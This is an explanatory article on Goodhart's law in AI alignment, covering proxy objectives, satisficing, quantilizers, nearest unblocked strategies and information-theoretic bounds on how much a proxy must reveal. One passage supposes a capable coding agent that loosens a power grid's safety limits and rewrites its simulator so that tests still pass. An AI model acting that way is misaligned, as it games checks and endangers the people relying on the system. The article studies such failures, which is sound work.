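# Goodhart's law and satisficing constraints: when restricting an agent by a proxy objective fails to protect the true one

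## What does it mean to restrict an agent by a proxy?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart gave the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The law is now a persistent concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system a measurable proxy instead. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that the problem grows with the optimization power applied to that proxy.

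Designers who know Goodhart's law often keep the proxy but restrict how the agent may pursue it. They forbid a plan they know to be disastrous, ask for a decent score instead of the highest possible one, or keep the agent close to what people already do. These restrictions protect the designers only under certain conditions, and stating those conditions requires defining some terms.

### The nail factory

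John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny ones, more like thumbtacks. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made lumps of steel. Stuart Armstrong, in *All I know is Goodhart*, uses a simpler version in which the agent running the factory earns its score from straight pieces of metal, but its designers want nails.

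A policy, written π, is a rule for what the agent does in every situation. The true objective U scores outcomes the way the designers would want, which here means counting nails. The proxy V is the function the agent receives, and it counts straight pieces of metal. The error W is the difference between them, W = U − V. Because luck also affects outcomes, V(π) is the average proxy score that policy π would earn. U(π) and W(π) are also averages, so U(π) = V(π) + W(π) for every policy.

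The subtraction makes sense only if U and V have a common scale, which is easy when both count objects and much harder when U is something like human welfare. One reader of Armstrong's post objected that nobody can compute W, since people only ever see measurements of what they value and never the value itself. The objection is fair in practice, but the definition is only meant for reasoning about what would follow if W had a given shape, which doesn't require computing W.

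The default policy π0 is a known, harmless course of action, such as doing nothing. The proxy-maximising policy π* has the highest V(π) of any policy. The figures below are invented. They describe a district with several factories, one of which the agent runs, and both counts include everything the district makes in a day. A rod must be at least 4.95 cm long to count as a piece.

| Policy | V (straight pieces) | U (true nails) | W = U − V |
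|---|---|---|---|
| π0: leave the machines off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Make ordinary nails from the factory's own steel | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Cut the factory's own steel into headless pins | 3,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| Buy all the metal in the district and store it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy all the metal and cut it into 5 cm rods | 9,900 | 0 | −9,900 |
| π*: buy all the metal and cut it into 4.95 cm rods | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

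The row for stored metal is included as a caution about W. Its error is zero because the proxy gives it a very low score, which is exactly right. A small error means that the proxy scores a policy accurately, even if that score is bad.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

People use "Goodhart's law" for both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that the proxy differs from the true objective, so W is not zero everywhere. The strong claim is that maximising the proxy leaves the designers worse off than the default would, or U(π*) < U(π0). In the table, U(π*) is 0 and U(π0) is 1,000. Armstrong argues that a designer who knows the strong claim is true already knows something useful about W.

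Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a proxy can fail into four variants:

- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy score also chooses for error, because part of any very high score is error in the policy's favour.
- Extremal: a very high proxy score lies in a region where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds.
- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy directly, and the action breaks the link that made it informative.
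- Adversarial: another agent with aims of its own exploits the fact that the designers steer by the proxy.

The regressional and extremal variants are the ones that matter for restrictions on policies. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that both can arise when somebody only selects from a set according to the proxy, without intervening to change how the world works. Choosing among policies is this kind of selection. The factory does intervene in the metal market, but V(π) and U(π) are scores of whole policies and already include whatever the policy causes.

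The regressional variant is fairly mild. Suppose that U varies across policies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy V is U plus independent noise of the same size, with both normally distributed. A policy with V = 4 then has an expected U of 2, which is half its score but still better than the expected U of 1.5 at V = 3. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law does not seem to have been about this effect, which may well be right historically. The effect still belongs in the discussion because it appears whenever the proxy is inexact, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put it at the lowest level of optimisation of the four variants.

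Extremal failure can undo the gains altogether. In a small example from a commenter on Armstrong's post, some people want U = x + 2y, but y has been 10 for as long as they can remember, so they adopt the proxy V = x. They start at x = 2, with U = 22, and raise x to 10, which brings U to 30. But x and y draw on one pool of resources, with x + y at most 20, and nothing in the early data would have warned them of this limit. Each further unit of x now reduces y by one. By the time x reaches 20, y has fallen to 0 and U to 20, below the starting 22. *Constructing Goodhart* describes the same pattern in a nail factory with too much perfectionism, where a push for more nails helps at first and does harm only past some best point.

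### Maximisers and satisficers

A maximiser picks a policy with the highest V(π) among those available to it. With no restriction, it picks π*. A satisficer accepts any policy whose score reaches a set level t, without looking for a higher score.

The idea of satisficing goes back to two papers that Herbert Simon published in 1955 and 1956. The earlier one, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, attacked the textbook "economic man", who knows all his options and computes the best of them. Simon proposed a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so Simon argued that two values can be enough even if the seller would prefer $25,000 to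 $16,000.

Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture describes satisficing in its mature form. The chooser forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, searches, and stops at the first one that meets it. The aspiration rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey later work and find that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the chooser knows all the options and their odds, but can do very well when he cannot know them or cannot compute the best choice.

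Simon wanted to save calculation, not to protect against a wrong objective. He tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions and estimated that it cut the lines of play worth examining from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100. His purpose matters when designers borrow the idea, because the house seller sets a threshold on the money he himself will receive, whereas a designer sets a threshold on V and hopes for U. Simon also says that his procedure does not guarantee a unique answer, since several alternatives may pass and the order of the search then determines which one is chosen. This is fine for the seller, who would accept any price that passes. But two policies that pass a threshold on V can differ enormously in U, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

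### Four ways to restrict the agent

Write Π for the set of all policies that the agent could follow. Each restriction replaces Π with a smaller set.

The most direct restriction is to exclude a policy that the designers know to be bad, usually π*. The agent may still choose any other policy in Π, however similar. In the nail factory, a maximiser that may not cut rods of 4.95 cm cuts rods of 5 cm instead. Its proxy score falls by one per cent, and the district still has no nails. Designers can exclude a longer list of policies, but the agent can still choose any policy not on the list.

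A floor admits the policies with V(π) ≥ t. A satisficer picks from this set, and Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model of selection likewise requires the proxy to clear a threshold. With t = 1,500, the factory may make ordinary nails, cut pins or cut rods of either length, but it may no longer stand idle, which was the only policy the designers were sure was harmless. Because π* has the highest possible score, any floor that admits at least one policy also admits π*.

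A cap instead admits only the policies with V(π) ≤ t. Any cap below 10,000 excludes π*. With t = 3,000, the agent may stand idle, make nails or cut pins. It may also buy up all the metal and store it, which is as bad for the supply of nails as π* and scores zero on the proxy. An agent optimizing for a high V has no reason to do that, but the cap allows it.

Designers can also cap the score without restricting the set of policies, so that the agent maximises the smaller of V(π) and t. This is nearly the opposite of excluding policies that score above t. Every policy that scores at least t now earns exactly t and ties for best, so the agent may choose any policy that a floor at t would admit, including π*.

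A floor and a cap together restrict V to a band. Between 1,500 and 3,000, the table contains only ordinary nails and headless pins, but it has only six rows and makes the restriction look safer than it is. The agent could also buy all the metal, cut 2,000 rods and store the rest, which puts V at 2,000, inside the band, but produces no nails. The term "proxy-bounded policy class" covers all of these sets, whether they have a floor, a cap or both.

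Another kind of restriction keeps the agent close to a trusted policy, and the proxy plays no part in defining the set of allowed policies. A trusted policy is a source of behaviour, often human, whose average harm the designers know or assume to be small. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this trust concerns the average, so the designers do not need to estimate the error of any single action. Defining the set requires a measure of distance. A simple choice is to fix a number k and allow the policies that take each action at most k times as often as the trusted policy does. If a human foreman orders a huge purchase of metal on one day in 1,000, and k is 10, the agent may do so on up to one day in 100. It may never do anything that the foreman never does. Within those limits, the agent can use the proxy as it likes. One such agent is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction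 q of the trusted policy's actions, ranked by the proxy.

### Correlation and mutual information

When designers restrict an agent with an exclusion, a floor or a cap, they use something they can observe (a proxy score or one known failure) as evidence about something they cannot. It therefore matters how one measures the strength of that evidence.

The usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information is more general. It measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before learning X, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. H(Y) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the values Y can take, where p is the probability of each value.

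Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y = X². The correlation is zero. Its numerator is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y; XY equals X³, which averages to zero, and so does X. A straight line through the three points is flat. Yet anyone who learns X knows Y exactly. Before learning X, Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so

H(Y) = 2/3 × log₂(3/2) + 1/3 × log₂(3) ≈ 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92 bits.

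Learning X removes all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about Y, so their mutual information is 0.92 bits. Learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X by the same amount on average, from 1.58 bits to 0.67.

Mutual information has no sign, so a proxy can contain information about the true objective even when maximising the proxy leads to a bad outcome. Suppose the proxy is X. An agent that maximises it picks X = 1, which gives the best outcome if the true objective is X² and the worst if it is −X². In both cases, the correlation between the proxy and the objective is 0 and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

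Wentworth gives an example in which the choice between the two measures decides whether a safeguard works. Engineers building a secure device worry that it leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the leaked signal and the internal ones. An adversary later recovers information from the leak using fourth-order statistics, which average products of four signal values, whereas correlation uses products of two. Zero correlation was a proxy for "no leak", and it failed once someone worked hard to get around it.

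If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information between the leak and the internal signals, the adversary could have learned nothing about those signals from the leak, because no calculation on data can yield more information about another quantity than the data already carry. Wentworth uses the case to argue that people can avoid Goodhart's law when they find a formulation exact enough to withstand pressure, though he adds that such formulations are rare. The guarantee also covers only the radio channel, so it doesn't protect against an adversary who bribes an engineer.

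### Two meanings of "little mutual information"

The engineers want mutual information to be zero, whereas designers who rely on a proxy want it to be high. A common complaint about these designers' restrictions is that it is too low, which can mean two different things.

It can mean that the proxy V carries little information about the true objective U, so that learning the proxy score of a policy drawn at random from some class reveals little about its true score. Floors and caps depend on this information because they sort policies by V alone.

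It can also mean that the known failure of one policy carries little information about another. Here the error function W itself is uncertain. The designers learn that W(π*) is hugely negative and ask what this implies about W(π) for an untried policy π. A commenter on Armstrong's post framed the problem this way, and suggested that the more freely W can vary from policy to policy, the less one failure implies about the rest. The designers need to answer this question to rule out any policy other than the one they saw fail.

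Either kind of information can be plentiful while the other is absent. Suppose that proxy scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and that each policy's error is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then tracks the true objective closely, with a correlation above 0.99 and about 3.3 bits of mutual information. But even a severe error in one policy gives no information about the error in a neighbouring policy.

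Suppose every policy in some class produces the same unknown number of nails, k, regardless of how many pieces of metal it produces. The proxy score then gives no information about the true score. But trying one policy is enough to learn k, and therefore the true score and the error of every other policy in the class.

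## Is it enough to know that maximising the proxy goes wrong?

Designers may know nothing about the error W except that the proxy-maximising policy π* is a disaster. *All I know is Goodhart* works out what an agent could do with that one fact. Armstrong's agent is better placed than an ordinary proxy maximiser because its goal is the true objective U, it knows the proxy V exactly, and it is unsure only about W.

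### Uncertainty alone changes nothing

The agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every error function that might be the real one. Armstrong first assumes that the prior is symmetric, so that any candidate W is exactly as likely as its mirror image −W. To compare policies, the agent computes

expected U(π) = V(π) + the average of W(π) over all candidates.

Each W cancels against its −W, so the average is zero for every policy and expected U(π) equals V(π). The agent therefore picks π*, exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect, even if it thinks enormous errors are likely.

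Maximising a proxy that is probably wrong can be correct behaviour, given the agent's prior. A reader's summary of Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) gives the example of a slot machine with several arms, where the player doesn't know which arm pays and never sees the winnings. If one arm has a 40 per cent chance of being the paying one and two others have 30 per cent each, a player who wants the highest expected winnings pulls the first arm every time, even though it is probably the wrong one. Uncertainty makes such an agent cautious only if the possible errors are lopsided, or if its returns diminish enough to make spreading its bets the better plan.

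The symmetric prior also implicitly assumes that the expected error is zero even for the policy with the highest proxy score. But in the noisy-proxy example of the regressional variant, a policy with V = 4 had an expected U of 2, so its expected error was −2. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, generalises this effect. The title is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, which is the tendency of the option that looks best to be one whose value somebody has overestimated. Even if a proxy is locally unbiased, a search for high scores finds the places where it errs upward. An agent with a symmetric prior over W doesn't expect this.

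Correcting for the regressional effect would not change the agent's choice, though. If every score shrinks by half, the same policy still has the highest score.

### Adding the one fact

Armstrong then questions whether W and −W are equally plausible. If the true objective is U = V + W, the mirror-image objective is V − W, which equals 2V − U. In the nail factory, this is twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of true nails, so π* scores 20,000 and π0 scores 1,000. Someone with that objective would strongly prefer π* to π0. Armstrong argues that nobody has such an objective, and that people who invoke Goodhart's law already assume this.

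*The reverse Goodhart problem* discusses the mirror image at more length. One commenter objected that it is cheating to use a mirror-image goal that is correlated with the proxy, since people need a proxy only because they can't measure their goal well. The reply was that the two goals are symmetric, because each is as well defined as the other given the proxy. This seems algebraically right. Any reason to find W more plausible than −W has to come from knowledge of what people value, not from the definitions of U and V.

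The knowledge that Armstrong adds is the strong claim of Goodhart's law. In his notation, where E(U|π) is the expected true score under policy π, it is

E(U|π0) > E(U|π*).

Since U = V + W, each side splits into two parts:

E(V|π0) + E(W|π0) > E(V|π*) + E(W|π*).

Moving the errors to the left and the proxy scores to the right gives

E(W|π0) − E(W|π*) > C, where C = E(V|π*) − E(V|π0).

C is never negative, because no policy scores higher on V than π*. In the nail factory, C is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. The left-hand side is 0 − (−10,000) = 10,000, so the condition holds by a margin of 1,000, which is the number of nails the district loses under π*.

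The agent now discards every candidate W that violates the condition. Armstrong points out that this removes more than half of the prior probability whenever C is above zero. If a candidate passes, its mirror image must fail, and both fail when the two errors differ by less than C.

Let W′ be the average of the surviving errors. The agent now maximises V + W′, and W′ is no longer zero. Under every surviving candidate, the error of π0 exceeds that of π* by more than C, so the same is true of their average. This outweighs the difference in proxy scores, so the agent always prefers π0 to π*.

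Armstrong concludes that even this seemingly trivial fact "dramatically reduces" the effect of Goodhart's law, but that it isn't enough to arrive at a good U. He also notes that a more powerful agent can reach a higher V, which raises C and so further narrows the range of possible true objectives.

### What the fact implies about a third policy

The argument shows that the agent won't choose π*, but not that it will choose π0, because other policies are available. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* raised this point by asking what one failure implies about other policies. If W can be any function, the agent finds a very different policy that also scores high on V by exploiting the proxy. The low value of W at π* is not evidence against this policy, because the proxy's errors at the two policies are uncorrelated.

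Someone replied in agreement, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". The commenter had also suggested fixing this by assuming that the default beats every policy that does too well on V, but suspected this might only be a complicated way to specify a satisficer.

The objection is strongest when W can be any function, and much weaker when the designers know its form. The case of U = x + 2y, where people use x as their proxy and don't notice that y matters, illustrates how much partial knowledge of the form can help. The commenter who devised it argued that knowing about Goodhart's law isn't enough to prevent it. Even people who knew that U was a sum of linear terms, that the proxy missed exactly one of them, and that x and y drew on a common pool could not tell when to stop raising x. They shouldn't start if the pool is already exhausted, and they should never stop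 if it is unlimited or if y turns out to be worth less than x.

Armstrong's fact does narrow this down if people know a little more. Suppose they know the weight of 2 on y and the starting point (x = 2, y = 10, U = 22), but not the size P of the pool. Maximising the proxy uses the whole pool for x, which gives x = P, y = 0 and U = P. If they learn that this is worse than where they started, they can infer that P is less than 22. P must also be at least 12, since they already use 12. The best place to stop is x = P − 10, beyond which more x displaces y, so it lies between 2 and 12. They now know that they shouldn't raise x past 12, but they still can't tell whether they should raise it at all.

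### A worked example with normal errors

A less structured example shows how strongly the errors must be related for the agent to return to its default once it knows that maximising the proxy goes wrong. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is not Armstrong's.

Suppose each policy's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The default π0 has a proxy score of 0, π* has a score of 10, and a second exploit, π′, has a score of 9.9. The errors of π0 and π* are independent. Before it learns anything, the agent expects the true scores to equal the proxy scores, so it prefers π*.

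It then learns that U(π0) > U(π*), which means that W(π0) − W(π*) is more than 10. The difference between two independent errors of this size has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A difference of 10 is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, so if the difference is normally distributed, it exceeds 10 with probability 0.079. When it does, it averages about 13.2.

Both errors started with the same spread, so each accounts for half of the difference. The agent raises its estimate of W(π0) to 6.6 and lowers its estimate of W(π*) to −6.6. The expected true score is now 6.6 for the default and 10 − 6.6 = 3.4 for π*.

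The result for π′ depends on ρ, the correlation between its error and that of π*. If the error of π′ is uncorrelated with that of π0, the agent revises W(π′) down by 6.6ρ, giving π′ an expected true score of 9.9 − 6.6ρ.

| Policy | V | Expected U before the fact | Expected U after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| π* | 10 | 10 | 3.4 |
| π′, if ρ = 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| π′, if ρ = 0.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
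| π′, if ρ = 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 |

If the errors are independent, the agent switches from π* to π′, which scores 0.1 lower on the proxy. It keeps π* only if the correlation ρ between the errors is more than about 0.5. A correlation that high would be reasonable for two lengths of steel rod, and for any two similar policies if the error changes smoothly from one policy to the next. But it would be hard to defend for two exploits that have nothing in common except a high score.

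The example also gives some precision to the remark about a single bit. A yes-or-no fact yields at most one bit on average, and it yields that much only when both answers are equally likely. Here the average is

0.079 × log₂(1/0.079) + 0.921 × log₂(1/0.921) ≈ 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.40 bits.

If the unlikely answer turns out to be true, the agent learns about 3.7 bits, which is more than the average. But all of that information concerns π0 and π*, so it doesn't help the agent judge π′ if the error on π′ is independent. The mutual information between the fact and W(π′) is then zero.

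The default comes out well in this example partly because its own error was uncertain. Its expected U of 6.6 is odd for a policy such as doing nothing, but the agent has inferred that the default is probably much better than it looked, since it beat a policy with a score of 10. If the designers already know that the default is worth exactly 0, the agent must attribute the whole difference to π*. The expected true score of π* then falls to −1.9, and that of π′ becomes 9.9 − 11.9ρ. The agent now returns to the default only if ρ is above about 0.83, because the default is a less attractive alternative, even though the agent has learned more about how bad π* is.

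Armstrong's remark about powerful agents also looks less reassuring in this setting. In the case with an uncertain default, a stronger agent might reach V(π*) = 20 and V(π′) = 19.9 while the errors keep their standard deviation of 5. The fact then has a prior probability of only 0.002, so it is far more informative about π*. The expected true score of the default rises to about 11.0, and that of π* falls to about 9.0. But the second exploit has also gained nearly 10 points, and the correlation needed to rule it out rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The restriction on W becomes stronger, as Armstrong says, but the agent is harder to keep away from other exploits. If the errors grew in proportion to the scores, the required correlation would stay near 0.5, so more power would not help in that case either.

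### Excluding exploits one at a time

When the agent moves to π′, the designers can exclude that too, and then whatever it moves to next. Yudkowsky calls this difficulty the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes designers who see that an agent's best plan is some X and add a penalty meant to cover everything like X. The next-best plan may then be the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

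*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the reason. The agent chose the banned behaviour because it scored well on the reward, and very similar behaviour will often score nearly as well and may be just as dangerous. The problem is much the same whether the designers add a constraint or rewrite the reward so that the banned behaviour no longer scores well.

This can be slow in the nail factory. Suppose the agent lengthens its rods by 0.05 cm each time the designers ban a length. The designers must ban 231 lengths, from 4.95 cm to 16.45 cm, before the score for rods falls to 3,000. That is still as high as the score for headless pins, which don't add to the supply of nails either.

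Nearest unblocked strategies and the commenter's objection to Armstrong involve different kinds of escape. The rod cutter moves to a policy that closely resembles the banned one. The new policy's error is almost certainly just as bad, and anybody who understood why the first length failed could predict this, but the ban doesn't capture that understanding. The commenter's agent moves to a very different policy, and the designers can learn nothing about it from their experience with π*, however they express that experience. An agent that reasoned about errors as Armstrong proposes could avoid the first kind of escape but could still make the second.

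One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* thought the problem of overly narrow bans was exaggerated, because people who patch today's systems usually know them well enough to write a fairly general rule, or to see that they should fix the model instead. No one who watched a robot break a white vase would write a rule that covered only white vases. The designers of the nail factory could likewise ban rods of every length at once. This is a fair answer for exploits that people recognise as alike, but it relies on their knowing which policies fail together, which in the worked example means knowing ρ.

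How much an agent learns from a series of failures also depends on ρ. Suppose the example has more exploits, scoring 9.8, 9.7, 9.6 and so on, and each turns out to be worse than the default. If the default is worth exactly 0 and the errors are all independent, learning about one exploit doesn't lower the agent's estimate of the next. The agent therefore tries every exploit with a positive score, just as an agent with a plain list of bans would.

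If every pair of exploits has a correlation of 0.5 instead, each failure lowers the expected true score of the remaining exploits. After one failure, the next exploit's expected true score is about 4, which is still better than 0, so the agent continues. It returns to the default after four exploits have failed. Excluding policies one at a time can therefore work when the exploits share a cause, provided that the designers survive the first few failures and notice each of them.

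The series can also end in a way that looks like success but isn't. If the value of the default, doing nothing, is uncertain, as it was in the table, the agent raises its estimate of that value each time the default beats an exploit. With independent errors, the estimate rises from 6.6 to about 9.3 after two failures and to about 10.9 after three. The agent then stops trying exploits, because the next one scores 9.7. It has learned nothing about the remaining exploits and stops only because its estimate of the default has risen so far.

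### Treating a ban as evidence

Armstrong argues more broadly that designers should give the agent everything they know about their own uncertainty. The single fact in *All I know is Goodhart* was a deliberately minimal case. The probability in the worked example is low, at 0.079, which may be why he would want to go further. Designers who worry about Goodhart's law are nearly sure from the start that maximising the proxy will do harm, so a symmetric prior describes their beliefs badly, and conditioning on one fact corrects only one part of it.

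*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) sets out the fuller version by contrasting an AI with a company manager. A company can't safely give its manager a complicated statement of everything it is unsure about, because the manager has his own goals and would use the complications to misbehave. It has to settle for something it can check, such as the share price. But the goal that designers give an AI is the AI's own motivation, so they can include all their doubts about it.

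On this view, designers should tell the agent that they have instructed it to avoid X, and explain how narrow and overconfident such instructions tend to be, rather than give it the bare rule "avoid X". Armstrong compares this with an image classifier that learns to recognise dogs. The classifier works because it treats the animals in its training photographs as examples of something broader, and it would be useless if it counted only those animals as dogs.

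Armstrong illustrates the idea with a robot that has to cross a grid to reach a flag. The robot loses one point for every turn it takes and 100 points if it runs over a baby. With only these penalties, it avoids the baby but smashes the vases, which people also valued. He then supposes that the robot faces six types of unfamiliar object. It has learned from examples labelled by people that they typically value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. The best route now takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

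The one-in-six estimate might itself be too low, which Armstrong also addresses. Suppose people discover in hindsight that they value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after the robot has broken too many things, and settle on one in six after repeated reminders that they underestimate. The robot can infer from these corrections that the estimate is still too low. It moves straight to one in three, and then risks crushing only a single object. If it learned that people valued still more of the objects, it would take the longest and safest route.

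This overcomes the objection about mutual information, but only by assumption. In the grid, one unknown number (the share of objects that people value) governs every object, so a correction about some objects changes the estimate for all the others, including types the robot has never encountered. Armstrong recognises that real preferences are less convenient. People may care only that one object of a type survives, or value certain objects only in pairs. A robot that models only the share of valued objects would not learn either preference, however many corrections it received.

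Wei Dai, a commenter on Armstrong's post, raised a different problem. The agent would never become fully certain about values, so it would keep spending resources on things that people might value but don't. The waste could be astronomical unless people could shut the agent down in time. But then, Dai argued, the agent's safety would come mostly from solving the shutdown problem. Armstrong accepted that the uncertainty would remain. He considered the loss tolerable compared with having an agent that maximised the wrong thing with full confidence, especially since he thinks that extra resources add less and less to what people value.

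Dai also asked how the agent could discover a mistake that the designers hadn't allowed for. Suppose that a certain kind of computation is terrible, but the designers gave it a value of zero and included no doubt about it. The agent then assigns that value a probability of 1, and if it updates by the rules of probability, no evidence can change its mind. Armstrong replied that the proposal was still aspirational, and that his main claim was only that Goodhart's law can be defeated in certain circumstances. He had already raised a version of this worry in his post, where he asked whether humans might be uncertain about the true objective in ways that no model given to the agent could include. He left the possibility open.

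## How much information must the proxy carry about the true objective?

In the worked example, learning that π* was a disaster gave the agent information about π* and the default, but none about unrelated exploits. Designers who want protection against those exploits have to put more information into the proxy. Two mathematical results set a minimum on how much. In both, the designers are uncertain about the whole true objective U, and I(U;V) is the mutual information between all of U and all of the proxy V.

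### The most that a choice can gain

The more general result comes from statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) studied analysts who compute many estimates from one dataset and report the most striking one. An analyst who tests 2,000 genes and reports the one most closely correlated with weight loss will usually overstate the correlation, because that gene ranked first partly through random error in its estimate. They proved a limit on the average overstatement that depends on the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the random errors in the estimates.

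The same inequality covers an agent that chooses among policies of uncertain value. Let μ(π) be the expected value of U(π) before anyone takes the proxy into account. If the agent uses the proxy to pick a policy T, then

|average of U(T) − μ(T)| ≤ σ√(2I).

Here I is the mutual information between the choice and the true values, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The true values must be sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that the average of e^{λ(U−μ)} is at most e^{λ²σ²/2} for every number λ. Roughly, large deviations from the mean are no more likely than for a normal variable with standard deviation σ. If an agent knows about U only through V, its choice cannot carry more information about U than V does, so I is at most I(U;V).

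This information does harm in the gene study because it is about noise. The agent's information is about what the designers want, and the inequality limits how much it can help. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) uses the same inequality to bound how far a learning algorithm's average error on new data can differ from its error on the training data.

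The square root comes from how much a distribution must change to shift its average. Statisticians measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average strength of the evidence that data from one distribution provide against the other. For a normal distribution, the smallest divergence that raises the mean by δ standard deviations is δ²/2 nats, achieved by sliding the whole curve along. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) includes a proof. Raising the expected value by one standard deviation therefore takes 0.5 nats, but raising it by three takes 4.5. The relationship is different in other models. The same paper analyses a problem of choosing actions with unknown rewards in which every unit of expected reward requires at least two nats.

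Suppose that the default policy is worth 3σ more than the prior mean of the policies that the agent picks. To match the default, the agent needs 3σ ≤ σ√(2I), so I, the proxy's information about the true objective, must be at least 4.5 nats, or about 6.5 bits. With less than that, the agent will on average do worse than the default, however it uses the proxy.

The actual gain can come close to the ceiling. If an agent picks the best of 1,000 policies whose values are independent and normal, its choice contains ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about their values, so the ceiling is 3.7σ. The average gain is about 3.2σ, and Russo and Zou note that the two figures converge as the number of options grows.

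The proxy's information about the true objective matters only if it affects the agent's choice. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who picks the biomarker with the highest variance and then reports its mean. With normally distributed data, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so this selection adds no bias to the reported mean, even though the choice depends entirely on the data. Similarly, a proxy could contain a lot of information about people's taste in music without helping an agent that runs a nail factory.

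The scale σ can be far larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a safe contains a prize worth 1, and its combination is 50 bits long. A random guess wins with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the value of a guess has a standard deviation of about 0.00000003. Someone who learns the combination uses 50 bits to gain the whole prize, which is more than 30 million standard deviations. The ceiling still holds because the smallest valid σ for such a guess is about 0.12. Fifty bits are 34.7 nats, so the ceiling is 0.12 × √(2 × 34.7), which is almost exactly 1.

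### Two kinds of ignorance

Six and a half bits is very little, but it is only enough for a single choice among options that are already known. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider designers who must fix the proxy before anyone knows which options the agent will have, and find that the proxy then needs much more information.

In the model, U and V score outcomes, and an outcome can be a complete history of everything the agent observes. The true score always lies between −1 and 1. An environment specifies how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The designers choose V without knowing the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and follows π*.

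Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that have no information about the true objective U. One follows an uninformed policy, which has zero mutual information with both the environment and U. For example, a robot controlled by a neural network with random weights will probably fall over and lie there. The contemporary value is the expected true score of the best uninformed policy, and it represents the designers' position before they deploy any AI.

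The other agent is highly capable but maximises an uninformed reward function, such as a reward model with random weights and no training on human feedback. It uses its understanding of the world to bring about whatever that function scores highest, and the result may look nothing like the world as people know it. Marklund and colleagues use the term "primordial value" for the best expected true score that such an agent can achieve.

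They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and well below the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold between the two and call an agent catastrophic if its expected true score falls below that threshold. The danger therefore comes from competence. If an electricity company's coding agent takes random actions, it will struggle even to get a change accepted. A very capable agent whose proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests can put the company at risk of a large blackout by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewriting the simulator so that the tests still pass.

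### The bound and why it multiplies

The remaining factor is attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, and average this probability over the environments the designers consider possible. Let a be the largest of these averages. If a is one in a million, then such an agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome the designers could name in advance.

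Write s for the safety threshold, and b for the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true score that goes with it. Theorem 1 states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(U;V) ≥ (1/a) × D(s‖b),

where D(s‖b) = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)). This is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that does so with probability b.

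Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a special case. A small share b of outcomes are safe, with a true score of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a score of 0. Each outcome is attainable with probability a, independently of the others. If a is one in a million, the same pattern results from a lottery in which every outcome gets a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, one label is drawn, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable.

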